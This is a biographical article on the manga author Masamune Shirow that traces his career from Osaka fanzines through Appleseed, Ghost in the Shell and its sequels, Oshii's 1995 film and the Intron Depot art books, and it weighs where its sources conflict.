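# Masamune Shirow: from Osaka art student to author of Appleseed and Ghost in the Shell

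## Art school, fanzines and the first books, 1980–1989

Masamune Shirow is the pen name of a Japanese author of manga, comics that usually run in magazines before being collected as books. Born in Kobe on 23 November 1961, he writes and draws science fiction about police squads, robots, cyborgs (people with machine parts) and the computers that govern them. His two best-known works are *Appleseed* (1985–1989) and *Ghost in the Shell*, begun in 1989 and adapted many times for film and television. He rarely gives interviews and keeps his face out of public view. Most information about his early years therefore comes from a handful of conversations, and reference works disagree about several of the dates.

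Sources also disagree about his real name. SF Encyclopedia's *Shirow Masamune* gives it as Masanori Oda, while the comics encyclopedia Lambiek gives Masanori Ota. Ota is better supported, since the surname is usually written 太田, which is read Ōta. Lambiek traces the "Masamune" in his pen name to Goro Nyudo Masamune, a swordsmith of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. The biographical entry *Shirow, Masamune* names the same swordsmith and explains "Shirow" as a compound of words for "warrior" and "young". In *Masamune Shirow* (1998), the translator Frederik Schodt wrote that the inspiration might be more local, the Kiku Masamune sake brewery in Kobe, which he toured with Shirow's editor. None of these sources cites Shirow for its explanation.

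### The usual way in, and his

A manga career in the 1980s normally began in Tokyo. A beginner helped an established author complete pages on deadline, and meanwhile showed samples to publishers until an editor offered space in a magazine. If the serial did well, the publisher collected it as a book. Schodt describes successful authors running what amounted to production lines, with many assistants, to keep up with demand. In a 1995 interview with Dark Horse, his American publisher, Shirow said the big publishers wanted twenty to thirty pages a week. He calculated that a slower pace of thirty pages a month, at $100 a page, brought in about $36,000 a year. This was a little less than the average salaried employee earned, though a book could add royalties.

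Shirow became a professional without working as an assistant or submitting work to a publisher as an unknown. He stayed in the Kobe area and told Dark Horse that there were almost no assistants to hire there, even if he had wanted them. He came up through fanzines (*dōjinshi*), the magazines and books that amateurs make and sell outside commercial publishing. Decades later, he told Young Magazine, the Tokyo weekly that had serialised *Ghost in the Shell*, that publishers in those days behaved as though fan manga did not exist and that nobody moved from fanzines into the magazines (*Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #01*).

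### Paint bottles, science magazines and the Game of Life

Shirow's father did lettering for a printing company. According to Nikkei Asia's *AI will not change humans, says “Ghost in the Shell” creator* (2025), which is based on an email interview, his father's art books, magazines and exhibition catalogues got Shirow drawing. His father's tools also fascinated him, but he could not work out what they were for until he was tall enough to see the top of the desk. The house also held rows of round bottles of paint. Shirow mentioned them in Young Magazine's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #02* (2023), when asked where he got his drawing ideas. He thought the rings of fine lines with which he draws cyberspace went back to those bottles and to the banks of gauges in Leiji Matsumoto's space-train manga *Galaxy Express 999*, which had struck him for the same reason.

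As a boy, Shirow painted watercolours in the hills and by the sea. In junior high and high school he mostly did judo. He then studied oil painting at Osaka University of Arts, and for a while thought of becoming a glass artist. He told Dark Horse that he had never bought a manga magazine before he met a fellow student who read manga and self-published. He thought this had left him short of the usual manga know-how, a lack that some readers kindly called a unique style and others called immaturity.

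In the same interview, he ranked animation and television drama, especially American and British drama, above manga among his main influences, and singled out the giant-robot series *Gundam*. The list he gave Nikkei Asia thirty years later includes an earlier robot series, *Tetsujin 28-go*, but also four manga authors: Yukari Ichijo, Leiji Matsumoto, Daijiro Morohoshi and Katsuhiro Otomo. Both accounts can be true, since he could have read manga as a student without buying the magazines, or caught up later. Still, the idea that he was a painter who came to manga knowing nothing about it is probably a bit exaggerated.

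Shirow got his science from magazines. From 1974, when he was about twelve, he bought *Nikkei Science* whenever he had the money, and in 2026 he edited a special issue of it. He told Young Magazine that science magazines then covered new subjects well before popular science fiction did. Researchers in them were always discussing where their fields were heading and how one might affect another, and he thinks some of that stayed with him.

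The Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is the most unusual influence he names. It runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives and any other live cell dies, while a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. The player only sets up the first pattern and watches what grows, travels or dies out.

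Shirow described the Game of Life to Young Magazine as a "hands-off observational computer game" and said that it later inspired the framework for what he calls his overarching universe, the fictional world shared by *Black Magic*, *Orion*, his later stories and many he has never released. He did not explain step by step how a grid of cells became a future history. He came closest in Young Magazine's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #03* (2023), where he said that the theme of the whole universe is roughly the answer the Game of Life would give if someone asked it what will become of humanity. He said he was after the wonder in probability and logic and had left the more popular themes of tragedy and emotion to others. A plausible reading is that he fixes a set of technologies and institutions, lets them act on one another, and then writes about the people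 living there a century later. That would fit his remark that *Ghost in the Shell* answers the question of what happened a hundred years before *Appleseed*.

This account warrants caution because Shirow gave it in 2023, some forty years after the fact, and did not mention the Game of Life in his 1995 answer about influences. The books may also fit together less neatly than the idea suggests. SF Encyclopedia finds so many contradictions between them that a single coherent history is hard to sustain, even for Shirow, who has assigned the second volume of *Dominion* to an alternate universe.

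### Atlas and *Black Magic*

Shirow's career seems to have begun in 1980, give or take a few months. His earliest story with a title and a date is *Areopagus Arther*, which SF Encyclopedia places in the fanzine *Atlas* that year. His work also appeared in the fanzines *Funya*, *Kintalion* and *Dorothy*, according to Lambiek. Setagaya Literary Museum in Tokyo, which mounted a large exhibition with Shirow's cooperation, dates the start of his career to 1980 in *The Exhibition of The World of Shirow Masamune* (2025), while the profile that *Young Magazine* prints with its interviews gives 1982. Shirow's own recollection is closer to the museum's date. He told Dark Horse that he had been drawing manga for around two years when *Black Magic* came out, and Anime News Network's *Black Magic (manga)* dates the first printing to 25 February 1983.

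*Black Magic* was Shirow's first book, a paperback that he issued through his self-publishing group, with a second printing in May 1984. It takes place on Venus, millions of years ago. The prologue, which a fan site reprints on its page *Black Magic*, recounts the planet's political history in two paragraphs. The Venusians build a giant computer, Nemesis, to take over every function of government and bring about utopia, and the planet submits to it. To carry out its orders, Nemesis creates bioroids, Shirow's word for artificial people, through genetic manipulation and trains them from birth. One of them, Chronos, takes power from the computer, then loses an election to another, Zeus. A law then bans the making of new bioroids. Nemesis, worried that the government will grow too strong, secretly makes one more, the heroine Typhon. Zeus destroys her just after her birth, but Nemesis recreates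 her and has her grow up hidden among ordinary people.

The stories are looser than this. One concerns a stolen submarine and its part in the development of Earth. Another, nearly half the book, follows the hunt for M-66 combat robots that have run out of control. In a third, Typhon fights to save a ship of space colonists. According to the fan site, Shirow later found the drawing embarrassing. The site also quotes him as saying that the book introduced most of his favourite elements: "bioroids, armored combat robots, magic, aliens". The book also has Greek names, self-governing computers and a worry about who restrains them, all of which came back in *Appleseed*.

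The book reached Harumichi Aoki, president of Seishinsha, a small publisher in Osaka. Aoki invited Shirow to make his professional debut with the company. Shirow asked him to wait, because he wanted to concentrate on painting until he finished his degree. Seishinsha published *Appleseed* and its own edition of *Black Magic* in 1985.

The robot hunt also became *Black Magic M-66*, a 48-minute animation released on home video in June 1987. A military aircraft carrying two M-66 androids crashes, and the androids begin to run a test program that a scientist had left loaded. Its target is Ferris, the granddaughter of the robots' designer. Sybel, a freelance journalist, works out what is happening and tries to reach the girl first. SF Encyclopedia notes how much the film has in common with James Cameron's *The Terminator*. It credits Hiroyuki Kitakubo alone as director, but the Setagaya Literary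 Museum lists Shirow as co-director. Shirow also worked on the script and drew the storyboards. Lambiek reports that he liked the result but was frustrated that he could not control every part of the production.

### *Appleseed*

*Appleseed* runs to four volumes, two published in 1985, one in 1987 and one in April 1989. SF Encyclopedia says it ran in the magazine *Comic Gaia* over those same years, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Shirow told Dark Horse that he drew it specifically for Seishinsha, and Schodt, who could consult Shirow's editor, notes that, unusually, it came out directly as a paperback. SF Encyclopedia's dates for the magazine run, February 1985 to April 1989, are the publication dates of the first and last books. *Comic Gaia* did carry chapters of an unfinished fifth volume in the early 1990s, which may have caused the confusion.

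Shirow said he drew the book upon graduating in 1985, but the first volume is dated 15 February 1985, and Japanese universities hold graduations in March. Either he drew it during his last year as a student or he graduated a year earlier than he remembered.

The story opens in an abandoned city after a world war. Lambiek and the entry *Shirow, Masamune* call it the Third World War. The Setagaya Literary Museum and the animation studio Production I.G call it the Fifth, which is the better choice because both worked with Shirow. Production I.G does so in its summary of a later series that keeps Shirow's setting and whose plot he supervised. According to that summary, the combatants killed almost half of the people on Earth without using nuclear weapons.

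Two former police commandos, Deunan Knute and Briareos Hecatonchires, are living in the ruins. Deunan is a young woman with exceptional fighting skills. Her partner Briareos, named after one of the hundred-handed giants of Greek myth, is a full-body cyborg with little left of his original body but his brain. Emissaries from Olympus, a rich and orderly new city, find the pair and bring them in to join its police. In *Trouble in Paradise*, a review of the second volume, James Nicoll (2015) points out how odd this police force is, since its officers are former cut-throats not much different from the criminals they chase. An elite squad called ESWAT soon recruits Deunan. Her skills are not the main reason. Some faction in the city's leadership wants to keep her where they can watch her, because she has a connection to the founders of Olympus that she knows nothing about.

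Olympus heads a world government, Aegis. A vast artificial intelligence named Gaia governs the city, and bioroids administer it. Some summaries describe the bioroids as half human and half robot, but Production I.G describes them as genetically engineered humanoids, which matches the prologue of *Black Magic*. Humans governing themselves have just killed half of their own kind, and the political question is whether the survivors should hand the job to people designed for it, under the supervision of a machine.

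Olympus is prosperous while the countries outside it are struggling, but its human residents live alongside bioroids who may be better at running things than they are. SF Encyclopedia calls this coexistence uneasy and increasingly fearful. Some residents resist, and the police spend much of the series fighting enemies inside the city. At one point Deunan has to think through whether to stop the computer Gaia. She realises that if she does, nothing will be left to hold the bioroids in check, but if she does not, the city will slide back towards the way things were before the war. She ends up wondering whether Gaia, rather than the bioroids, was the danger all along. In *Black Magic*, a computer quietly made an agent to restrain the government, whereas here the computer itself is the restraint, and the characters have to work out who, if anyone, restrains it.

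*Appleseed* shows both a utopia and its dark side, and Shirow says he did not mean to settle which view is right. When *Animerica* (2005), an American magazine, asked him why he showed both, he answered that the good and bad sides of an idea are often two views of one thing, that neither is absolutely correct, and that he wanted to encourage readers not to be one-sided. Trish Ledoux, who interviewed him in the 1990s, took a gloomier view of the books. The entry *Shirow, Masamune* quotes her as saying that utopian experiments keep failing because humans are "only human".

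In *Appleseed*, Shirow also first worked out much of the technology that people now associate with *Ghost in the Shell*. He told Young Magazine that this included full-body and partial cyborgs, satellites and security services that watch everyone, artificial brain enhancements, and several ways of hacking. In one scene someone hijacks police robots by wireless, and in another the staff of a control room are hacked through their eyes as they look at a screen. He said readers in the 1980s, before mobile phones, did not understand either scene, and he turned to visible cables for his next series. When Dark Horse asked him in 1995 to pick his best work, he declined to choose between his books but acknowledged that *Appleseed* stood out the most.

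### The Seiun Award and the English editions

In August 1986 the first volume of *Appleseed* won the Seiun Award, the Japanese counterpart of the Hugo Award for science fiction, at a convention in Osaka. Lambiek lists *Black Magic* as the Seiun winner and *Appleseed* as the winner of a "Galaxy Award" in the same year. These are probably the same prize, as *seiun* means "nebula". Toren Smith, a comics writer who had done some work for the American publisher Eclipse, attended the convention, and Smith's essay *The Protean View*, printed in Eclipse's edition of *Appleseed*, names *Appleseed Book One* as the winner.

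Smith had gone to Japan hoping to license manga for American readers. He told Ervin-Gore (1997) that he had planned to knock on publishers' doors and persuade people, which he later realized was impossible. His friend, the novelist James P. Hogan, was a guest at the Osaka convention and took him along, and Smith met people there who could introduce him properly. One of them, the science fiction writer Tetsu Yano, recommended *Appleseed*. The translator Mikuru Abo helped with introductions, and Aoki at Seishinsha cheerfully answered each request with "no problem!" Smith founded Studio Proteus that same year. The company found manga, arranged the rights in Japan, translated and lettered the pages, and gave them to an American publisher ready to print.

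Eclipse began publishing *Appleseed* in 1988 and *Black Magic* in 1990, and Dark Horse later took over both. Shirow's Japanese was hard to translate. Smith described it as clipped, highly stylised and often terse, and warned readers that some exchanges would only make sense later, as in Alan Moore and Dave Gibbons's *Watchmen*. Schodt, who translated *Ghost in the Shell* with Smith, once spent days in a library looking for a scientific term that Shirow had invented.

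Schodt thinks Shirow had wide exposure in North America and Britain before he was popular with the mainstream in Japan, which is unusual for a manga author. This was presumably partly because a small Osaka publisher with one prize-winning book was easier to deal with than a large Tokyo one. Schodt also credits Shirow's style, which Smith thought was un-Japanese enough to appeal to American comics readers.

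### *Dominion* and the day job

The Tokyo publisher Hakusensha soon made Shirow an offer, which led to *Dominion*, a comedy about a police squad that patrols in tanks. In its future city, the air is so toxic that people wear masks outdoors, and crime is bad enough to seem to justify the tanks. Leona Ozaki, who dotes on her miniature tank Bonaparte, pursues a gangster called Buaku and his two catgirl accomplices, who have kidnapped a winged girl with the power to clean the air. The story is much lighter than *Appleseed*, though pollution has damaged its world as war damaged the world of the earlier series. An animated version followed in 1988.

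Anime News Network's *Dominion (manga)* lists *Dominion* in the autumn 1985 special issue of Hakusensha's monthly *ComiComi*, and SF Encyclopedia has the serial running from January to August 1986. The profile in *Young Magazine* dates it from 1984 and names Seishinsha as the publisher, but neither detail is correct for the first appearance. A 1984 start would also put it before *Appleseed*, which Shirow calls his debut. Seishinsha published a later edition in 1993.

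Around this time an editor from *Young Magazine*, whom Shirow refers to only as Mr. Y, came looking for the person in western Japan who was "drawing unusual manga". Otomo, the author of *Akira*, had told the editor about Shirow, apparently after hearing of him from Kitakubo. The meeting eventually led to *Ghost in the Shell*. Mr. Y asked whether Shirow stayed away from Tokyo because he hated it. Shirow remembers answering that he didn't hate it at all, but had family responsibilities and a day job in Kobe.

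Shirow told Dark Horse that he became a high school teacher at the time of his debut and taught for five years, which gives roughly 1985 to 1990. He did not name his subject in that interview, but Schodt, who met him in 1998, says it was art, which fits his degree in oil painting. SF Encyclopedia repeats a less well-supported rumour that he taught art at a night school. His teaching years cover all four volumes of *Appleseed*, the whole of the first *Dominion* and the film work. He said he gave up teaching because schools only wanted teachers to transmit information, and he could have a deeper dialogue with people through manga.

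## Ghost in the Shell and its sequels

Mr. Y, the *Young Magazine* editor who had sought Shirow out on Katsuhiro Otomo's recommendation, asked him whether he wanted a contract. Shirow replied that contracts were hard on manga authors who missed their deadlines. He told *Young Magazine* in 2023 that Mr. Y was flexible and came up with several kinds of contract, which later helped with arrangements for films, games and merchandise.

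Since Shirow came from fanzines, Mr. Y started by ordering two short stories. Shirow delivered *Gun Dancing* and *Pile Up*, light pieces in which he toned down his usual heroines and machines. They appeared in the *Young Magazine Pirate Edition*, a spin-off of the weekly. SF Encyclopedia lists e-books of both from 2002. The stories must have been a test of the author, because Shirow had finished designing *Ghost in the Shell* before he drew them. By then he was also busy with another book, *Orion*, and he "shamelessly" told Kodansha that a weekly serial would be difficult.

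The new series ran in the *Pirate Edition* too. Shirow told Dark Horse that an episode averaged forty pages and took him around forty days. That is about seven pages a week, far fewer than the big publishers wanted.

Shirow had several projects ready, all set in the same fictional world. He offered Kodansha the one set in Japan and nearest to the present, because he thought it would have the widest appeal and be the easiest to get into. He already roughly pictured it as the prehistory of *Appleseed*. The English title came first. Professor Latinx's *Ghost in the Shell*, a University of Texas page, traces it to Arthur Koestler's *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), a book about the mind. The magazine wanted something flashier, so Shirow came up with *Kōkaku Kidōtai*, roughly "mobile armoured riot police", and asked to keep the English words on the title page, even if only in small print.

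The three volumes did not reach readers in the order of their numbers, and the gap between magazine and book was sometimes more than ten years:

| Work | Magazine run | Japanese book edition | English book edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ghost in the Shell* | 1989–1990 | October 1991 | December 1995 |
| *Ghost in the Shell 1.5: Human-Error Processor* | 1991–1996 | July 2003 | October 2007 |
| *Ghost in the Shell 2: Man-Machine Interface* | 1997 | December 2000 (box set), June 2001 (standard edition) | January 2005 |

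The first serial began in May 1989 according to SF Encyclopedia and in April according to Professor Latinx. Both may be right, because Japanese magazines usually go on sale before their cover date, and the issue is dated May.

### Section 9

The first volume begins in Japan in 2029. Many people have a cyberbrain, a brain with implants that connect it directly to networks. Some have only a simple interface, while others have also replaced most of their bodies. They are still people because they have a ghost, the characters' word for the mind or self. Because cyberbrains connect to networks, a skilled hacker can break into one, plant false memories and manipulate the victim, a crime known as ghost hacking.

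Public Security Section 9 is a small counter-terrorism unit of former soldiers and police detectives under an elderly chief, Daisuke Aramaki. Its field commander is Major Motoko Kusanagi, a full-body cyborg. Most chapters cover separate cases involving corrupt officials, companies and hackers, and the unit spends much of its time quarrelling with rival ministries.

Shirow told Young Magazine that Batou, Kusanagi's burly subordinate, gave him the most trouble. He wanted someone who took her orders but had equal presence and could chat with her. A more formal Batou would have been too plainly her inferior, but in the original design he was condescending and behaved like the senior partner. Shirow needed Togusa to explain things, because the others are all veteran specialists who would never stop to do so. Togusa also makes mistakes that turn out badly for Kusanagi and Batou.

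The Fuchikomas, the unit's small robots, came easily to Shirow. He said they were the only characters he let act for themselves while he followed along, an approach he credited to the manga author Tetsuya Chiba. He said they look like spiders because he likes spiders. He told Schodt that he used to spend a lot of time watching jumping spiders, which hunt without a web and seemed to him close to robots programmed with a goal.

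When characters in the series exchange data, they often plug a cable into the back of the neck. Shirow included the cables for the readers' benefit, but he chose the neck for engineering reasons. A connection there would be near the nerve clusters that lead to the brain, and its heat would be easier to manage. He suspected that the folds of the cerebrum would make it hard to fit power and communications implants any higher up.

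### The Puppet Master

The Puppet Master at first seems to be a human criminal who ghost-hacks people and commits crimes through them. The people Section 9 catches are victims who know nothing about who is using them. Then the Puppet Master turns up in an artificial body with no human brain.

It is a program that Section 6, an arm of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, developed in secret, and it became self-aware while moving through the networks. It then asks for political asylum, which SF Encyclopedia aptly describes as the attempted defection of an AI weapon. The program says that it is a living being. When told that it is merely a program built to preserve itself, it replies that the same is true of DNA. The comparison answers that objection without proving that the program is alive.

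The artificial body is destroyed, and Section 9 thinks the matter is over. Kusanagi suspects it isn't, and later finds the Puppet Master inside her own cyberbrain, where it asks to merge with her.

Kusanagi asks why the Puppet Master doesn't simply copy itself. It answers that copies would have the same weaknesses as the original, so a single virus could wipe them all out. Living things get round this by having offspring that differ from their parents, and by dying, but the Puppet Master can do neither. If it merges with Kusanagi, it will become part of something mortal, and she will send its varied offspring out into the net. In return, she will gain its abilities. She asks for a guarantee that she will still be herself afterwards, and it says there is none.

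The case for merging with Kusanagi is stronger than the case against copying. A program this capable could presumably vary its copies by making random changes to each one, but they would all start from the same design, whereas Kusanagi brings a different mind with a different history.

She agrees. The result is a single being with both their pasts, and it leaves Section 9.

Nikkei Asia reads this story as partly mythical. Kusanagi sees the Puppet Master as an angel during their encounter, which suggests that their merger is the next step in evolution and perhaps the start of a new species. Shirow intended the mythology. He told Young Magazine that the conflict between monotheism and polytheism, and people's basic thinking about philosophy and drama, had not changed since ancient Greece.

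His own summary of the plot focuses much more on the technology. He said the first volume was about people who gain new functions through skull implants, culminating in the first person to have a working AI accompany them. The AI runs on a network of micromachines, tiny devices laid over the nerves of the person's "biological spinal column". The phrase is odd for a full-body cyborg like Kusanagi, and presumably means that she kept part of her spinal cord as well as her brain.

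The two readings are compatible, as the first person to live with an AI in her nerves might well be the start of something new. But they differ in emphasis, and most readers have probably favoured the angel reading. Shirow gave a likely reason when he said that he had "failed a bit" in making the relationship between the brain and the micromachines clear in the pictures, since that relationship is much harder to draw than an angel.

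### The marginal notes

Shirow also wrote notes in the white space around his panels. According to Nikkei Asia, he uses them to explain what characters intend, introduce his sources and discuss how physical space relates to the soul. Many are about practical matters. He writes, for example, that a hacker could copy information from a cyberbrain without anyone noticing, that food for cyborgs would have started out as pills or paste, and that a Fuchikoma needs new fluid for its neurochips every two months. He also says that he based a three-dimensional viewing room on the crude golf simulators of the time.

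The note about the angel shows how much Shirow's margin notes can change the meaning of a scene. In it, he suggests that Kusanagi may have imagined the angel. It could then be the form her mind gives to a huge amount of unfamiliar data, and the merger could be exactly the technical event he described in 2023. Readers who see only the picture will naturally conclude that the Puppet Master is, or is becoming, some kind of higher being. The note doesn't rule that out, but it makes the angel part of what Kusanagi saw rather than a fact about the Puppet Master.

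The notes are slightly at odds with what Shirow told Schodt in 1998, that he did not deliberately include many explanations because his characters would find their own world obvious. He may have been thinking of the dialogue, which leaves a lot unexplained. He admitted that readers sometimes complained, and called the balance between too simple and too complex a "tug of war".

### *Orion*

Shirow drew *Orion* for Seishinsha over the same period. It began in the magazine *Comic Gaia* in 1990 and came out as a book in 1991. SF Encyclopedia describes it as a retelling of Japanese myth, set in a galactic empire that mixes science with magic, in which the magical armour is clearly a kind of giant robot. Schodt calls it a "metaphysical spoof" on Buddhism, Taoism, Shinto and quantum physics.

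When Schodt asked whether he was trying to fuse science with religion, Shirow said he had no such plan. He said technology was becoming a black box for most people. They put something in and get a result but cannot explain what happens in between, so they treat a computer much as they would treat magic. He added that computers are not magic, and that science and magic converge only in how people perceive them.

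Shirow called the religious side of his work closest to animism, with gods in the sense of nature and no all-powerful God. His example was a dragon that rises from a pond to heaven and makes rain fall. Water evaporates from the pond and later falls as rain, so the dragon story and a weather report describe the same phenomenon in different ways. He said he had tried to play with this idea in *Orion*. The idea also fits the angel in *Ghost in the Shell* fairly well.

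### The two sequels

*Man-Machine Interface* explores what happens after the merger. Shirow thought other beings like the new Kusanagi would soon appear. Once there were many, what had been one woman's personal business would become a problem for society, with everyone trying to seize the initiative. The book is about the resulting conflicts.

*Man-Machine Interface* takes place on a single day, 6 March 2035, about four and a half years after the merger. The combined being has been travelling the net, merging with other ghosts and producing variants that the book calls isotopes. One of them, Motoko Aramaki, heads the investigative division of Poseidon Industrial. Someone attacks a plant where a subsidiary grows cloned organs in pigs, and her investigation brings her into contact with other isotopes. Section 9, the focus of the first book, is no longer the main subject.

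Shirow told Young Magazine that the later volume's themes were so different from the first's that he probably should have used different characters, a different setting and a different title. He had considered a new title at the time, which would have sounded the same in Japanese but ended with the character for "body" instead of the one for "unit". The change would have signalled that a new kind of being had replaced the police squad, but only to people who saw the title in print.

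He made the book digitally and had a miserable time with the equipment, including a hard disk failure that destroyed 16 gigabytes of data. He also kept revising it. The 2000 box set had more than 140 pages that were not in the magazine version, and the standard edition six months later had 24 colour pages and over twenty large changes. The first printing sold more than 100,000 copies in Japan.

*Human-Error Processor* follows Section 9 after Kusanagi has left, in four stories: "Fat Cat" (1991), "Drive Slave" (1992), "Mines of Mind" (1995) and "Lost Past" (1996). Batou, Togusa and the others handle cases involving a man's strange behaviour, a witness hunted by cyborg assassins, a series of murders and a bungled kidnapping. Kusanagi appears in "Drive Slave" as a private contractor.

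Shirow agreed with his interviewer that he had not originally planned this volume, and said he made it from elements left out of the first. These must have been ideas rather than finished pages, because all four stories appeared after the first serial had ended. In early 1995 Dark Horse announced that Shirow was working on "Part 2" and would serialise it that autumn. "Mines of Mind" appeared in 1995 and *Man-Machine Interface* ran in 1997, so "Part 2" may have meant the stories that were only later labelled "1.5".

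Shirow told Young Magazine that every volume had gaps in what it covered, and that this upset him a lot. He said his lack of technique at the time had made the gaps inevitable. The interviewer politely disagreed, but Shirow has a point. To follow the story in order, readers must go from the first book to one published twelve years later, then back to one from 2001. Even then, the Puppet Master's earlier history is missing, and Shirow has left it to a later series by another artist.

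### Oshii's film

By the time *Man-Machine Interface* reached the magazine, many people outside Japan knew Kusanagi from Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell*, which opened in Japanese cinemas in November 1995. Manga Entertainment, a company based in London and Chicago, paid for part of the film. Schodt says Oshii made it with a foreign audience in mind.

Shirow hardly took part in Oshii's film. In *Mamoru Oshii's Drive to Increase Information and Immersion* (Asahara, 2024), an interview in several parts, Oshii recalled that when he visited Shirow before production, Shirow told him, in effect, "do whatever you like". The two have spoken only a few times. Shyness was only part of the reason Shirow stayed out of the film. Before it was released, he told Dark Horse that anyone who animates a manga should at least rewrite the story, since some manga read superbly but have the wrong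 pacing or length for the screen.

Oshii followed the manga more closely than that permission required. He reread it about twenty times, worked out the plot himself in roughly a month and quoted every line he could use. The film keeps the Puppet Master's origin, request for asylum and argument about copies, as well as the merger. Kazunori Itō wrote the screenplay, and SF Encyclopedia credits him with diligently removing Shirow's inconsistencies and shifts of tone.

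Schodt found that Oshii's film had lost Shirow's playfulness and "wacky humor" and was in many ways a different work, "more Oshii's than Shirow's". The film also drops the Fuchikomas and most of the unit's unrelated cases. Kusanagi, who pulls faces and breaks rules in the manga, is grave in the film and hardly changes expression.

Kusanagi also looks different in Oshii's film. Oshii told Asahara that Shirow drew the men of Section 9 as realistic, bulky, middle-aged figures but gave Kusanagi a doll's face and an unnaturally thin neck. Manga readers get used to this, he said, but on screen she would seem to have come from another series. His team broadened her shoulders, added muscle, made her face more realistic and reduced her chest so she could hold a rifle properly. Some staff complained about the last change.

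The setting also moved to a city modelled on Hong Kong. Kodansha's *GHOST IN THE SHELL*, a page on the official site, describes the markets, slums and towers as a departure from the world of the manga. Oshii's reasons were partly practical. He had less than ten months for production, photographs of real streets reduced the animators' work, and a city full of canals needs fewer moving cars, which are hard to animate.

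The film had a very small release in American cinemas. The Numbers' *Ghost in the Shell (攻殻機動隊) (1995)* records takings of $54,939 from seven cinemas over the weekend of 12 April 1996. It succeeded on videocassette. Schodt reports that it topped *Billboard*'s American video sales chart in one week of August 1995, but the year must be wrong, because the film had not yet opened anywhere. Anime News Network's *Ghost in the Shell (Dub.VHS)* (2011) dates the American cassette to 18 June 1996, and the 24 August issue of Billboard (1996) lists the film at number one in Top Video Sales. Kodansha says that no Japanese film had topped the chart before. The Los Angeles Times' *National Video Rentals* (1996), which uses *Billboard*'s figures, has it at number nine in the week ending 6 September, its eleventh week on the chart.

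By the end of 1997 the video had sold over a quarter of a million copies, according to Schodt. The English edition of the manga, a $25 paperback of more than 350 pages, had reportedly shipped nearly 30,000 copies by early 1998. That was a good number for such a dense and expensive comic, but about eight videos were sold for every book shipped. Shirow had a cult following in America before the film, but SF Encyclopedia argues that much of his fame in the later twentieth century came from Oshii's film, and the sales figures support this. Video buyers would at least have come across his name, since Anime News Network's description of the cassette calls the film "this Shirow Masamune story" and does not mention Oshii.

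## Illustration, art books and collaborations, 1992–2026

Shirow had begun to turn from comics to illustration before Oshii's film made him famous abroad. In July 1992 Seishinsha published *Intron Depot 1*, a large-format book of 226 illustrations from 1981 to 1991, 193 of them in full colour. Most came from his own manga, and *Appleseed* and *Ghost in the Shell* supplied the largest shares. He left out 34 colour pages of *Ghost in the Shell* because he thought reprinting them might devalue that book. The title presumably means something like a warehouse for offcuts, since an intron is a stretch of genetic code that a cell copies but cuts out before making a protein.

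Shirow wrote a short note for each picture, explaining where the idea came from, how he painted it or whether the machine in it would work. He also included pictures he considered mistakes, and he criticized most of the others.

The series reached its fourteenth volume in 2026:

| *Intron Depot* | Published | Work from | Mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1992 | 1981–1991 | his own manga |
| 2, *Blades* | 1998 | 1992–1998 | fantasy games and novels |
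| 3, *Ballistics* | 2003 | 1992–2002 | military science fiction, mostly for games |
| 4, *Bullets* | 2004 | 1995–1999 | designs for animation and games |
| 5, *Battalion* | 2012 | 2001–2009 | designs for games and animation |
| 6–7, *Barb Wire* | 2013 | 2007–2010 | novels by Sōji Shimada |
| 8, *Bomb Bay* | 2018 | 1992–2009 | *Dominion* and magazine covers |
| 9, *Barrage Fire* | 2019 | 1998–2016 | games, novels and posters |
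| 10, *Bloodbard* | 2020 | 2004–2019 | mobile and online games |
| 11, *Bailey Bridge* | 2021 | 2012–2014 | novels |
| 12–14, *Burnout Velocity* | 2024–2026 | 2015–2016 | novels by Ryo Hoshino |

After the first volume of the series, most of the pictures are for other people's games, animation and novels. The books also come out long after the pictures are drawn. The 2026 volume contains pictures from 2016, so the series is a poor guide to what Shirow is drawing now.

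Illustration could pay much better than manga. Shirow told Dark Horse in 1995 that artists generally received between $500 and $5,000 for the use of one picture on something like a video game package, as much as they would earn for five to fifty pages of manga at $100 a page. He did not give money as a reason for changing direction, and in the same interview he said he liked working alone and thinking up his own stories. He complained that scriptwriters too easily ask for "a heroic clash of mounted armies", which the artist then has to draw.

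### From the copier to the computer

Tommy interviewed Tsuyoshi Katsurada, a deputy editor of *Young Magazine* who has been Shirow's editor since 2001, in *Vast and profound, bold and precise, philosophical, mystical and scientific*. Katsurada was struck by how clean Shirow's original pages are. They have none of the uneven patches of black or dabs of white paint over mistakes that most artists' originals have, and the pages of *Ghost in the Shell* look more like printed reproductions than manuscripts. Even a rough draft of *Appleseed* has very few stray lines.

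The panels are also unusually dense, which Katsurada puts down partly to viewpoint. Shirow often draws people from below. Most artists avoid this angle because it makes the face smaller and shows the nostrils, but it lets him fit in more of the surroundings. He also uses many wide shots, which are tedious to draw but make it clear where everyone is. Katsurada, who is not a neutral judge after 24 years as his editor, thinks Shirow is even better than Otomo at filling a single panel.

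For colour work, Shirow made textures on a colour photocopier, a method he explained to Dark Horse. He copied images of rock or metal onto transparent adhesive film, changing the colours and sizes or swapping positive for negative, then cut out pieces and stuck them into the painting. He usually painted in acrylic, in several thin layers. According to Katsurada, Shirow copied aluminium foil for the opening spread of *Ghost in the Shell* because of how it reflected light, and retouched the result himself. Katsurada doubts that a modern copier could reproduce the effect, because part of its appeal came from the machine's errors.

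Shirow drew some of his lettering on a separate sheet of film too, so that foreign publishers could replace it without touching the picture.

Recolouring, resizing and layering are also basic operations in image-editing software, so the computer probably suited habits he already had. He told Animerica that by January 2005 he was using Photoshop for flat images, LightWave to build three-dimensional models, and Cinema 4D to arrange and render them. He still used a Power Macintosh G4 because his software and years of old data would not work with the newer G5.

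The cartoonist Herpich (2021), in *Impressions of Shirow Masamune*, admires Shirow's ink and paint work but finds his digital work amateurish and complains that its elements never blend. In 1995, Shirow had described a similar problem in his paintings, saying that his characters' flat faces looked odd against very realistic surroundings. Computer-rendered backgrounds must have made this mismatch harder to avoid.

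### The unfinished comics

Shirow left several comics unfinished in the early 1990s. The best known is the fifth volume of *Appleseed*, which stopped after four chapters ran in *Comic Gaia* in 1991 or 1992 (sources differ). The chapters came out again in Japan in 1996 with design notes. Dark Horse Comics published the English edition, *Appleseed Hypernotes*, in 2007 and advertised a story of more than eighty pages.

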